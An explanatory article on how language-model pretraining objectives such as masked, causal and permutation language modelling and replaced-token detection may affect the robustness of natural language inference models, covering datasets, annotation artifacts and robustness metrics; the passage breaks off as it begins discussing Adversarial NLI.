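# How pretraining objectives affect the robustness of language understanding

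## Language inference and what counts as robustness

A language model is a neural network that learns the patterns of a language from large amounts of raw text. Its pretraining objective is the prediction task it learns from, such as filling in a hidden word or guessing the next one, which needs no human labels. Researchers often then train the model further on a smaller set of labelled examples for a particular task.

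Natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, is one of the most common tests of pretrained language models. Many models do well on ordinary NLI test data but much worse on examples that contain typos or swapped words, or that were written to make the model err. Establishing the causal effect of the pretraining objective on the size of this drop in performance requires care about what the test data contain and how the drop is measured.

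### The task and its datasets

An NLI example consists of a premise, a hypothesis and a label. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave annotators the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true if the premise is, so its label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might or might not be true, so its label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" can't be true, because the dogs can't run and sit at the same time, so its label is contradiction.

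The contradiction label depends on the assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat. Bowman and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by basing each pair on a single photograph. About 2,500 crowd workers read photo captions without seeing the photos, and for each caption wrote one new sentence per label. This produced the 570,152 pairs of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers independently chose a label. All five labels agreed for 58% of these pairs, and an individual label matched the majority 89% of the time. A model with 92% accuracy on SNLI therefore agrees with the majority more often than the average worker did, and scores can't rise much further.

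Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept the writing procedure but replaced the captions with text from ten genres of American English, including government reports, travel guides, fiction and telephone conversations. Only five of the genres appear in the training data of their corpus, MultiNLI (MNLI). The "matched" test set comes from those five and the "mismatched" set from the other five, so MNLI also tests transfer to new genres. That test turned out to be very mild, since the strongest model in the original paper scored 72.3% on matched and 72.1% on mismatched data.

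Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) is older and far smaller. It comes from a series of annual challenges. According to *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), the organisers took short texts from applications such as question answering and machine translation. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine language understanding tasks, merged four of these challenges and combined neutral and contradiction into a single label, "not entailment".

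| Dataset | Training pairs | Development pairs | Test pairs | Labels | Source of the premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,152 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 | Photo captions |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 3 | Ten genres of speech and writing |
| RTE (in GLUE) | about 2,500 | 277 | about 3,000 | 2 | News and Wikipedia |

The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists 277 examples in RTE's development set. At 70% accuracy, the standard error from sampling alone is about 2.8 percentage points on a set of that size, so a three-point gap between two models may well be chance.

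### From raw text to a classifier

A language model operates on tokens, which are frequent words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all models in this field are Transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A Transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of information from other positions in the text.

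In an encoder, every position can attend to the whole text, while in a decoder, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The decoder sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. In NLI, if the premise comes first, a decoder therefore computes the vectors for the premise without any information about the hypothesis, whereas an encoder can use each sentence to revise its representation of the other.

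Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set out the procedure that most later NLI experiments follow. BERT is an encoder, and its smaller version has 110 million parameters. During pretraining it learns from unlabelled books and Wikipedia articles. During fine-tuning, the second step, it receives the premise and the hypothesis as one sequence, with a separator token between them and a special classification token in front. The final layer yields a vector C for the classification token. A new matrix W, with one row per label, turns C into one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

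p = softmax(CWᵀ)

Fine-tuning minimises −log p for the correct label and adjusts all the network's parameters. The new matrix, which maps a vector of length 768 to three labels, has 2,304 weights. All the other parameters start from their pretrained values, so one might expect the pretraining objective to affect the finished classifier.

Fine-tuning also takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues say that it takes no more than an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's processors for machine learning, for any result in their paper. Pretraining takes far more, which helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from models that somebody else had pretrained and released. But the larger BERT, with 340 million parameters, sometimes failed to train well on small datasets, so the team ran several restarts and kept the one that did best on the development data.

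### Why high clean accuracy can mislead

Clean accuracy is accuracy on test data drawn in the same way as the training data. It has a weakness on SNLI and MNLI because of how people wrote these datasets. Workers had to write three sentences per premise, quickly and many times over, so they fell into habits that appear in both the training and test sets.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how much these habits reveal about the correct label. They trained fastText, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI and 53.9% on matched MNLI. Without the premises, it should have done no better than always choosing the most frequent label, which yields 34.3% on SNLI and about 35% on MNLI.

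Certain words in a hypothesis hint at its label. "Nobody", "never" and "nothing" suggest contradiction, since negating the premise is the quickest way to contradict it. Purpose clauses and added adjectives suggest neutral, and generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" suggest entailment. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the instructions encouraged some of these patterns, because the sample entailed hypothesis about the dogs contains both generic words and the sample neutral one ends in a purpose clause. Length is another clue. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

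In parallel work, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a hypothesis-only neural network on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, it beat a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people wrote the hypotheses. The network gained nothing on several datasets where people only judged ready-made pairs. But the pattern isn't clean, because the network also scored 86.6% on a dataset that other researchers had generated automatically from linguistic annotations, above the best published result for a model with access to both sentences.

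Pretrained models can exploit the same clues. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on hypotheses alone and obtained 71.8% on SNLI and 62.0% on MNLI. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports a result that seems to point the other way. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a model that learns to predict words in shuffled order, were fine-tuned on complete pairs, and the premise was removed only at test time. All three models fell to between 35% and 36% on MNLI, no better than always guessing the most frequent label, and the paper takes this as a sign that they do not rely on the artifacts.

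That inference seems too strong. An input without a premise is unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, and a model may give nearly the same label to every such input. We would learn little from this about which clues the model uses when the premise is present. The hypothesis-only experiments show that the clues exist and that a model can learn them, but not that a model given both sentences depends on them.

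Splitting the test set gives better evidence that models depend on artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues called an example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier had got it right and "hard" otherwise. The best of the three full models they tested, all from before BERT, scored 77.0% on matched MNLI overall, but 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. The hard examples may be harder for other reasons too, so artifacts may not explain the whole gap. The problem with the artifacts is how often each clue goes with each label. They aren't errors in the data; a model that learns that a dog is an animal, for instance, has learned something true.

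Researchers are still working on the problem. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again includes a hypothesis-only baseline, this time with ELECTRA, a model pretrained to spot replaced words.

### Kinds of test

If ordinary test data share the quirks of the training data, a robustness test has to use data that differ in at least some of those quirks. Researchers have built such tests in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

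The simplest method is to perturb ordinary examples by rule. A program introduces a typo, or appends a phrase that is true whatever the premise, and keeps the original label because the edit should not change the relation between the sentences. Such tests are easy to produce, and because they are made without using a model, they don't put any particular model at a disadvantage. However, the altered sentences can look unnatural.

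In a hand-built challenge set, experts choose a phenomenon and construct examples around it. Wang and colleagues edited natural sentences to make a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples in which premise and hypothesis share most of their words. They also checked it for artifacts using hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI and MNLI, which scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to guessing. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) instead used templates to build HANS, a dataset that tests whether models treat shared words as proof of entailment.

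People can also write adversarial examples against a live model. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset by Nie and colleagues, a writer receives a premise and a target label and keeps writing hypotheses until the model, called the adversary model, misclassifies one. Other people then verify the label. The adversary model scores low on the finished test set because the examples were selected to fool it, so comparing its score with that of a model that played no part in the selection is unfair.

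Automatic word substitution produces test examples without a human writer. An attack program replaces words with near-synonyms or changes a few characters, and queries the model after each edit until the prediction changes. Researchers can run the attack separately on each model, which gives each model a different test, or collect the altered examples into a fixed benchmark such as AdvGLUE.

Adversarial filtering selects examples from an existing pool without adding new text. A model sorts the pool, and researchers keep the examples that it gets wrong or cannot solve by shortcut. The hard part of SNLI is a basic case, and later methods repeat the filtering many times. Gururangan and colleagues warned that filtering can produce artifacts of its own. If researchers remove every contradiction with the word "no", the word remains mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue for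 those labels.

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, show how much the choice of test affects whether a model counts as robust. They fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters and looked at those with at least 85% clean accuracy. On Breaking NLI, a challenge set of simple word replacements, the best of these scored 6.7 points higher than on ordinary data. On the last round of ANLI, the best scored 42.5 points lower.

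### How to measure the loss

Let a be a model's clean accuracy and h its accuracy on the hard set, meaning whichever perturbed, challenge or adversarial set is in use. The literature reports mainly four quantities:

- accuracy on the hard set: h
- absolute drop, in percentage points: a − h
- relative drop: (a − h) / a
- attack success rate: of the examples that the model classified correctly before an attack, the share that the attack turns into errors

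The choice among them can reverse a ranking. The figures in the following table are invented.

| Invented example | Clean accuracy | Hard-set accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 33.3% |
| Model B | 70% | 45% | 25 points | 35.7% |

Model A has higher accuracy on the hard set and a smaller relative drop. Model B has a smaller absolute drop, so reporting only that number would make B look more robust. The absolute drop favours weak models because they have less accuracy to lose. A model that guesses at random loses nothing and would count as perfectly robust. The relative drop only partly corrects for this, since it treats zero as the floor, while guessing among three balanced labels already yields 33% accuracy.

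Published tables also contain such reversals. On development data, the hypothesis-only network of Poliak and colleagues beat the majority-label baseline by 20.9 points on their automatically generated dataset and by 20.1 points on matched MNLI. These gains were 32% and 57% of the baseline score, respectively.

The attack success rate is closely related to the relative drop. The two are equal if the hard set consists of attacked versions of the clean examples and the model's earlier errors remain errors. But the success rate is calculated on the assumption that the attack leaves the true label unchanged, which Gupta and colleagues found is often false. For three of the five attack programs they examined on MNLI, the edits changed the correct label in about 40% of cases, so the model's new answer was not necessarily wrong. They proposed counting an attack as successful only if the label stays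 the same and a separate detector does not flag the edit. Under this definition, the success rate of the attack program TextFooler against the largest GPT-2 model fell from 94.9% to 6%. The 6% figure is also uncertain, because the detector was trained on TextFooler's own output, the sample was 100 examples, and GPT-4 judged the labels with an estimated error of 10–20%. Even so, there is reason to be cautious about high success rates in papers from before 2023.

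### The objective as a possible cause

None of these measures can show why one model loses less than another. BERT and RoBERTa both learned mainly by predicting hidden words, yet when Nie and colleagues fine-tuned them on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa scored 90.8% on matched MNLI and BERT scored 86.7%. This gap in clean accuracy shows that other parts of pretraining can matter a good deal. Nie and colleagues also suggest that BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet may have different weaknesses because they learned from different text collections. Comparing released models like these therefore mixes the effect of the objective with the effects of data and compute.

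The question is then whether the objective still affects hard-set accuracy after controlling for clean accuracy, pretraining data and model size. Controlling for clean accuracy is debatable, because an objective might raise clean and hard-set accuracy together. That would be useful to anyone choosing a model, but it would be a gain in general quality rather than in robustness specifically. Controlling for data and size is less controversial, and the cleanest way to do it is a matched comparison, in which researchers pretrain the models themselves and vary little besides the objective.

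## How the pretraining objectives work

All the objectives start from the same raw text, but they differ in which words a model has to predict and which other words it can use to predict them. The meaning of a matched comparison depends on these differences.

The running example is the sentence "The doctor was paid by the actor", with each of its seven words treated as one token for simplicity. The sentence contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it, so a model that relies only on which words occur will misjudge the pair.

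Pretraining objectives fall into two families. Auto-encoding models use the context on both sides to recover corrupted tokens, as in masked language modelling, or to identify them, as in replaced-token detection. Auto-regressive models learn to predict tokens one at a time, each from those already given, as in causal and permutation language modelling.

### Masked language modelling

BERT learns by masked language modelling (MLM). A program selects 15% of the positions in a sequence at random and hides most of the tokens there, and the model has to predict the originals. Fifteen per cent of seven is about one, so suppose the program selects position 4. The input is then:

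> The doctor was ____ by the actor

The blank stands for a special mask token. The model has to predict "paid" and can use all six remaining words, on both sides of the gap. It computes a vector for the masked position and compares it with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, meaning the vector that the model has learned for that token. A softmax turns the results into probabilities. The loss, which training minimises, is:

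MLM loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x̃), summed over all positions t in M

Here M is the set of selected positions, xₜ is the original token at position t, x̃ is the corrupted sequence, and p is the probability the model assigns to the original token. The loss is about 1.6 if the model assigns "paid" a probability of 0.2, and about 0.1 if it assigns 0.9.

The mask token never appears in fine-tuning data, which creates a mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning. To reduce it, Devlin and colleagues use the mask token at only 80% of the selected positions. At another 10% they substitute a random token, which might produce "The doctor was window by the actor", and at the remaining 10% they leave the original word in place. The correct answer is "paid" in all three cases. Across the whole text, 12% of tokens become mask tokens, 1.5% become random words, and 1.5% stay unchanged but still count towards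 the loss. Because the input doesn't show which of the ordinary-looking words the encoder will have to predict, the encoder needs a useful representation of all of them.

The remaining mismatch seems to do little harm to clean NLI accuracy. Devlin and colleagues pretrained versions of BERT with other proportions and fine-tuned them on MNLI. Accuracy was 84.2% with the standard 80/10/10 rule, 84.3% with the mask token used every time, and 83.6% with every selected word replaced by a random one, so that the mask token never appeared. The mismatch had a larger effect when the team kept BERT's parameters fixed and fed its vectors to a separate network that finds names in text. That network scored 94.0 with constant masking and 94.9 with the standard rule. Fine-tuning apparently lets the model adapt well enough, at least for unperturbed text.

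Another weakness of MLM is that it predicts each gap in a sequence separately. Given "The ____ was paid by the ____", the model predicts "doctor" and "actor" from the same five words, so neither prediction can take the other word into account. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai et al., 2019) uses the example "New York is a city" with the first two words hidden. MLM trains the model to predict both "New" and "York" from "is a city", but not "York" from "New".

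Later models chose the masked tokens differently. BERT's preprocessing made ten differently masked copies of the data in advance, so over 40 passes the model trained on each copy four times. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) instead drew a new mask each time a sequence came up. In its reimplementation of the smaller BERT, this made almost no difference to accuracy on MNLI, which was 84.3% with fixed masks and 84.0% with new ones. *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) masked runs of up to three whole words. The probability of a run of n words is proportional to 1/n, so 6 in 11 runs have one word, 3 in 11 have two and 2 in 11 have three. Longer runs presumably make it harder to guess a word from its immediate neighbours.

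### Causal language modelling

Causal language modelling (CLM) is next-word prediction, the objective of the GPT models. The input is the unaltered sentence, and the model makes a prediction at every position. It predicts "doctor" from "The", "was" from "The doctor", "paid" from "The doctor was", and so on until it predicts "actor" from the six words before it. The loss is:

CLM loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t from 1 to T

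T is the number of tokens, and x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the tokens to the left of position t. The sum follows from the product rule of probability, under which the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. This equality is exact, whereas MLM requires the assumption that the hidden words are independent of each other.

CLM needs a decoder, which blocks attention to later positions. Without that restriction, information about "paid" could reach the position that has to predict it, and the model could copy the answer. MLM prevents this copying by removing the word from the input, so BERT can use an encoder.

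A decoder computes the vector for "doctor" from "The doctor" alone, so it produces the same vector whether the sentence continues with "was paid by the actor" or "paid the actor". Only the vectors for later words can encode who paid whom. An encoder can also use "was paid by" to compute the vector for "doctor".

### Permutation language modelling

XLNet's objective, permutation language modelling (PLM), predicts tokens one at a time, as causal language modelling (CLM) does, but varies the order. The seven tokens of "The doctor was paid by the actor" have 7! = 5,040 possible orders, and XLNet draws one at random for each training sequence. This is called the factorisation order because it determines how the sentence's probability is split into factors. If the order is 6, 1, 3, 7, 5, 4, 2, the corresponding words are "the", "The", "was", "actor", "by", "paid" and "doctor".

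Each token keeps the encoding of its original position. An attention mask, a table of which positions may attend to which, blocks access to tokens that come later in the order drawn for prediction. Shuffling the text itself would teach the model to read scrambled sentences, but fine-tuning uses sentences in their normal order.

In this example, the model predicts "paid" from "The", "was", "by", "the" and "actor", so it uses words on both sides of "paid" even though it is auto-regressive. It then predicts "doctor" from the same five words and "paid". Over many random orders, each word serves as context for every other word.

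Words early in the order have hardly any context, and Yang and colleagues found that training on complete orders converged slowly. XLNet therefore uses partial prediction, in which only the last tokens of the order are targets:

PLM loss = −E Σ log p(x(zₜ) | x(z₁), …, x(zₜ₋₁)), summed over t from c + 1 to T

Here z is the factorisation order, zₜ is the t-th position in it, and x(zₜ) is the token at that position. The first c tokens in the order serve only as context, and E is the average over random orders. In the example, c is 5. A constant K sets the share of tokens used as targets to about 1/K. The large XLNet uses K = 6, or about 17% of tokens. At that rate a seven-word sentence would have only one target, but the example uses two to make it easier to show how one prediction can depend on another. In practice, XLNet chooses its targets as runs of one to five neighbouring tokens.

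An ordinary Transformer can't carry out this task because the standard formula for predicting a token doesn't include that token's position. If a second order starts with the same five positions but ends with 2, 4, the next target is "doctor" instead of "paid". The available context is identical, so the model would give each word the same probability in both gaps.

XLNet solves this with two-stream attention, which gives each position two vectors:

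- The content vector encodes the token itself as well as its context. Other positions draw on it when the token is part of their context.
- The query vector encodes the target's position and the context, but not the target token. The model uses it to make the prediction.

Both streams share the same parameters. In the first layer, each token's content vector is its embedding, and all positions share one learned query vector. In every later layer, the query vector collects information from the content vectors of tokens earlier in the order. Researchers drop the query stream before fine-tuning, leaving a normal Transformer with the additions XLNet takes from an earlier model, Transformer-XL.

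Permutation language modelling (PLM) and masked language modelling (MLM) are similar. According to *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (2019), XLNet's training, which uses PLM, can be treated as MLM with randomly drawn attention masks. If "paid" is the only target in a seven-word sentence, both objectives predict it from the other six words. MLM replaces "paid" with a mask token, while PLM blocks attention to it.

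This is also how PLM avoids the mismatch caused by the mask token. However, in *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) doubt that it removes the mismatch entirely, because XLNet uses two streams during pretraining but only one during fine-tuning.

### MPNet, a combination of masking and permutation

PLM creates a different mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning. During pretraining, the model has no access to the positions of words that come later in the factorisation order, so it can't determine the sentence's length if the last word is among them. During fine-tuning, it always has the full sentence. *MPNet* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by combining the two objectives. It predicts tokens in a random order, as XLNet does, but puts a mask token at each position that it hasn't yet predicted.

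With "paid" and "doctor" as targets, predicted in that order, the available context is as follows.

| Objective | Context for "paid" | Context for "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| MLM | The ____ was ____ by the actor | The ____ was ____ by the actor |
| PLM | The, was, by, the, actor | The, was, paid, by, the, actor |
| MPNet | The ____ was ____ by the actor | The ____ was paid by the actor |

In MPNet, the actual word replaces its mask token once the model has moved on to the next target. The loss is that of PLM with one more condition:

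MPNet loss = −E Σ log p(x(zₜ) | x(z₁), …, x(zₜ₋₁), m), summed over t from c + 1 to T

Here m stands for the mask tokens at the target's position and at all positions still to be predicted after it. Song and colleagues designed the attention so that each prediction uses exactly as many tokens as the sentence contains, since using more would add another difference from fine-tuning.

The MPNet paper gives the average share of a sentence's tokens and positions that each objective uses when 15% of the tokens are targets. MLM uses all positions but only the 85% of tokens that are not targets. PLM also uses the targets it has already predicted, on average half of the 15%, so it uses 92.5% of both tokens and positions. MPNet uses 92.5% of tokens and all positions.

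MPNet scored 88.5% on MNLI development data, and a RoBERTa model of the same size, pretrained on the same 160 GB of text, scored 87.6%. But MPNet also masks whole words and encodes the relative positions of words, so its objective may not account for the whole gain. MPNet also reintroduces the mask token, which XLNet was designed to avoid.

### Replaced-token detection

ELECTRA learns by replaced-token detection (RTD), which involves two networks. The generator is a small masked language model, and the discriminator is the model that researchers later fine-tune. One training step on the example sentence proceeds like this:

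1. A program masks 15% of the tokens, which gives "The doctor was ____ by the actor".
2. The generator computes a probability for each possible word in the gap, and the program draws one at random according to these probabilities, say "seen".
3. The discriminator receives "The doctor was seen by the actor" and has to decide for each of the seven words whether it is original or replaced.

The right answer is "replaced" for "seen" and "original" for the other six. If the generator had produced "paid", that word would count as original as well. The discriminator has access to the whole altered sentence, and its input never contains a mask token. Its loss is:

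RTD loss = −Σ (oₜ log D(x′, t) + (1 − oₜ) log(1 − D(x′, t))), summed over t from 1 to T

In this formula, x′ is the altered sentence and D(x′, t) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to token t being original. The value of oₜ is 1 if the token is in fact original and 0 if the generator replaced it. Both networks train at the same time, on a weighted joint loss:

joint loss = MLM loss of the generator + λ × RTD loss of the discriminator

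Clark and colleagues set λ, the weight on the discriminator's loss, to 50 because that loss is usually much smaller than the generator's. Random guessing between the discriminator's two answers gives a loss of about 0.7 per token, compared with about 10.3 for random guessing among the generator's 30,000 vocabulary entries.

The arrangement resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to fool a discriminator, but ELECTRA's generator learns only to predict the hidden words, as BERT does. The discriminator's errors don't affect the generator through the sampled words, because the usual method of computing gradients doesn't work through random sampling. Clark and colleagues tried to get around this with reinforcement learning, but the resulting generator was worse at filling gaps (58% accuracy against 65%) and its samples had little variety. ELECTRA's generator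 also doesn't take random noise as input, which a GAN's generator usually does.

The generator has to be good enough to produce plausible replacements but not so good that it keeps restoring the original token. For the large ELECTRA model, Clark and colleagues raised the masking rate from 15% to 25% because at the lower rate the generator predicted the original token so often that few replacements remained. They discard the generator after pretraining.

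ELECTRA's generator and discriminator share their token embeddings. He, Gao and Chen (2021) consider this a mistake in *DeBERTaV3*. They argue that MLM draws the embeddings of similar words together, since similar words fit the same gaps, while RTD pushes them apart so that the discriminator can tell a word from a plausible substitute. In DeBERTaV3, only the generator's loss updates the shared embeddings, and the discriminator adds a separate correction trained only on its own loss.

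As evidence, He and colleagues report the average cosine similarity between embeddings when the two networks were trained with separate embeddings. It was 0.45 in the generator and 0.02 in the discriminator, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. But they averaged over all pairs in a random tenth of the vocabulary, and almost none of these pairs would have been synonyms. The figures therefore mainly show that the discriminator's embeddings are more spread out overall, not that RTD separates similar words in particular.

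### Tasks about pairs of text segments

The objectives described so far concern individual tokens. Some models also learn a sentence-level task, in which they classify a pair of text segments that may each contain several sentences.

BERT is trained with next sentence prediction (NSP). In half of the training pairs, the second segment follows the first in the original text, and in the other half it comes from elsewhere in the corpus. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" might be paired with "She put the money in a drawer" as a true continuation or with "The glacier has retreated since 1850" as a false one. ALBERT uses sentence order prediction (SOP) instead. The two segments are always consecutive in a document, and the model decides whether they are in the original order or swapped.

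Both tasks have the same form of loss:

sentence-level loss = −log p(y | A, B)

A and B are the two segments as the model receives them, and y is the correct label, one of two possible labels. BERT adds this loss to its MLM loss. It makes the prediction from the vector of the classification token, which is also used to predict the label in NLI. Devlin and colleagues deliberately gave the task a form similar to NLI because they wanted the model to learn about relations between sentences.

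NSP may be too easy to teach models much about how segments relate. BERT reached 97–98% accuracy on it. Lan and colleagues suspect that models solve it largely by comparing topics, since a segment from another document is usually about something else, and that MLM already teaches models about topics. In SOP, the two segments share a topic whether or not they are in the right order, so the model has to use the logical or temporal order of the text. RoBERTa and XLNet dropped NSP after it brought no consistent gain in their own tests.

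### Training signals per sequence

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on sequences of 128 tokens for 90% of its training steps. The number of predictions a model makes on a sequence of that length differs greatly between pretraining objectives.

| Objective | Predictions per 128 tokens | Possible answers for each |
|---|---|---|
| MLM (15% of tokens) | about 19 | whole vocabulary |
| CLM | 127, or 128 with a start token | whole vocabulary |
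| PLM (K = 6) | about 21 | whole vocabulary |
| MPNet (15% of tokens) | about 19 | whole vocabulary |
| RTD, discriminator | 128 | 2 |
| NSP or SOP | 1 | 2 |

ELECTRA's generator makes about 19 further predictions, but apart from the shared embeddings, what it learns from them is lost when researchers discard it.

Clark and colleagues see RTD's larger number of predictions as its main advantage over MLM, and their ablations largely support this. But each RTD prediction can convey less information. A choice between two labels conveys at most one bit, so the discriminator receives at most 128 bits from a 128-token sequence. A choice among 30,000 tokens can convey up to 14.9 bits, or 283 bits for 19 masked tokens. The labels in RTD are also very unbalanced. If the generator restores the original token 65% of the time, only about 7 of the 128 tokens are replacements, and a discriminator that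 always predicts "original" is right for 95% of the tokens.

A model can learn less than these upper limits allow, because many hidden words are easy to guess and convey little information. Still, RTD provides a signal about every word in its context, while MLM trains directly on only one word in seven.

Causal language modeling (CLM) makes about as many predictions as replaced token detection (RTD) and chooses from as many possible answers as masked language modeling (MLM), but it makes many of its predictions from very little context. Devlin and colleagues found that MLM converged slightly more slowly than left-to-right training but overtook it in accuracy almost immediately.

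### How an objective might affect robustness

These differences suggest several hypotheses about why one model might handle altered text better than another. For most objectives, one can argue either that the objective helps or that it hurts.

Replaced-token detection (RTD) trains a model to notice words that don't fit their context. This might help against attack programs that swap in near-synonyms, because the generator's replacements are similar to theirs. But a robust NLI model has to give the same answer despite the swap, and RTD doesn't train it to do that. If He and colleagues are right that RTD makes the representations of similar words less alike, swapping synonyms could affect an RTD model more than an MLM model. Less similar representations could help, though, when a small change does alter the label. "Pacific" and "Atlantic" both fit "a boat sank in the ____", so MLM encourages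 similar representations for them, but a model must distinguish them to recognise a contradiction.

**Masked language modelling (MLM)** trains a model on incomplete text and, through random replacements, on some wrong words. A fine-tuned model might therefore use the rest of the sentence to work around a misspelt word. However, a model can often fill a gap from the topic alone. For example, "paid" is a reasonable guess whether the doctor paid the actor or the actor paid the doctor, so MLM may do too little to teach a model who did what to whom.

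Permutation language modelling (PLM) avoids the mask token, so pretraining text looks more like fine-tuning text. Varying the context used to predict each word might also prevent a model from depending too much on any single word. But PLM never inserts wrong words into the input, so a model trained on mostly correct text may be less prepared for typos.

A model trained with causal language modelling (CLM) sees only the left context, so it cannot use later words to correct the vector of a misspelt one, and a typo near the beginning can affect the vectors of all later words. A distracting phrase at the end leaves all earlier vectors unchanged, but this may not help much, because a classifier would normally use the vector at the last position, which is the only one that can attend to both complete sentences. CLM might also make a model more sensitive to word order, since the next word depends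 heavily on the exact words just before it.

Next sentence prediction may teach a model that two segments on the same topic belong together. In natural language inference, this could reinforce a tendency to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Sentence-order prediction does not encourage this, because its segments share a topic under both labels.

### Why released models do not isolate the objective

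Comparing the scores of released models is a poor test of these ideas because the models differ in much more than their pretraining objectives, as the table shows. The table lists large versions of each model. Training compute is given relative to BERT and calculated from estimates by Clark and colleagues, which don't cover DeBERTaV3 or GPT-2.

| Model | Objective | Sentence-level task | Parameters | Training text | Compute (BERT = 1) |
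|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | MLM | NSP | 340 million | 16 GB | 1 |
| XLNet (2019) | PLM | none | 360 million | 126–158 GB | about 21 |
| RoBERTa (2019) | MLM | none | 355 million | 160 GB | about 17 |
| ALBERT (2019) | MLM | SOP | 235 million | 16 GB for the baseline versions | about 160 |
| ELECTRA (2020) | RTD | none | 335 million | 33 billion tokens, as for XLNet | about 16 |
| DeBERTaV3 (2021) | RTD | none | about 430 million | 160 GB | – |
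| GPT-2 (2019) | CLM | none | 1.5 billion | 40 GB | – |

Yang and colleagues give sizes for XLNet's text collections that add up to 158 GB, while Liu and colleagues list 126 GB for the same model. The parameter count for DeBERTaV3 is an estimate, based on 24 layers of width 1,024 (about 302 million parameters) and embeddings for 128,000 tokens (131 million). The same calculation gives 333 million for BERT, close to the published number. The 40 GB figure for GPT-2's training text comes from OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes this text as the contents of millions of web pages.

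PLM appears only once in the table, so any effect it has cannot be separated from that of XLNet's architecture, which can also reuse vectors from the preceding stretch of text. CLM also appears only once, and its effect may reflect GPT-2's size and training on web pages. RTD appears twice, but DeBERTaV3, unlike ELECTRA, uses separate attention vectors for a word's content and its position. ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer, so it has fewer parameters than BERT even though it needs far more compute.

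The models' vocabularies also differ, so two models may receive quite different tokens for the same misspelt word. This could affect their robustness to typos in particular. BERT has about 30,000 tokens, RoBERTa about 50,000 and DeBERTaV3 128,000. RoBERTa's tokens are made of bytes, the basic units of digital text, so it can represent any string without an "unknown" token.

RoBERTa has the same architecture as the large BERT, and Liu and colleagues' step-by-step results show why it performs better. BERT scored 86.6% on matched MNLI development data. RoBERTa scored 89.0% when trained on roughly the same text with larger batches, no NSP and about 3.4 times the compute. Training on ten times as much text raised its score to 89.3%, and training for longer raised it to 90.2%. Liu and colleagues concluded that data and training time might explain gains that other researchers had credited to new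 objectives.

On the same development data, XLNet scored 90.8% and the large ELECTRA model 90.9%. Both were trained with different objectives from RoBERTa's, but their scores differ from its score by less than a point. Even a clear difference between two of these models on a perturbed test set could come from the training recipe.

Yang and colleagues made a closer comparison of MLM and PLM in smaller models, all trained on BERT's text. A Transformer-XL trained with BERT's objective reached 84.9% accuracy on matched MNLI. The PLM versions reached 85.6% or 85.8%, depending on K, but they also reused earlier text and predicted words in runs. The change of objective therefore accounts for at most one point of clean accuracy in that experiment.

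## Masked against permutation pretraining on Adversarial NLI

Switching from masked to permutation language modelling improved XLNet's score on ordinary MNLI data by at most one point, but the difference could be larger on harder examples. For some evidence on this, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on the same labelled data and tested them on Adversarial NLI (ANLI). They used the released models, which also differ in pretraining text and compute. RoBERTa was also at a disadvantage because the people who wrote most of the test examples were trying to fool it.

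### How people wrote the examples

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, tried to fool the adversary model. Each premise was a passage of several sentences. After each attempt, the worker saw the probability that the model assigned to each label. Workers had up to five attempts in round 1 and ten in later rounds, and after fooling the model they explained what might have confused it.

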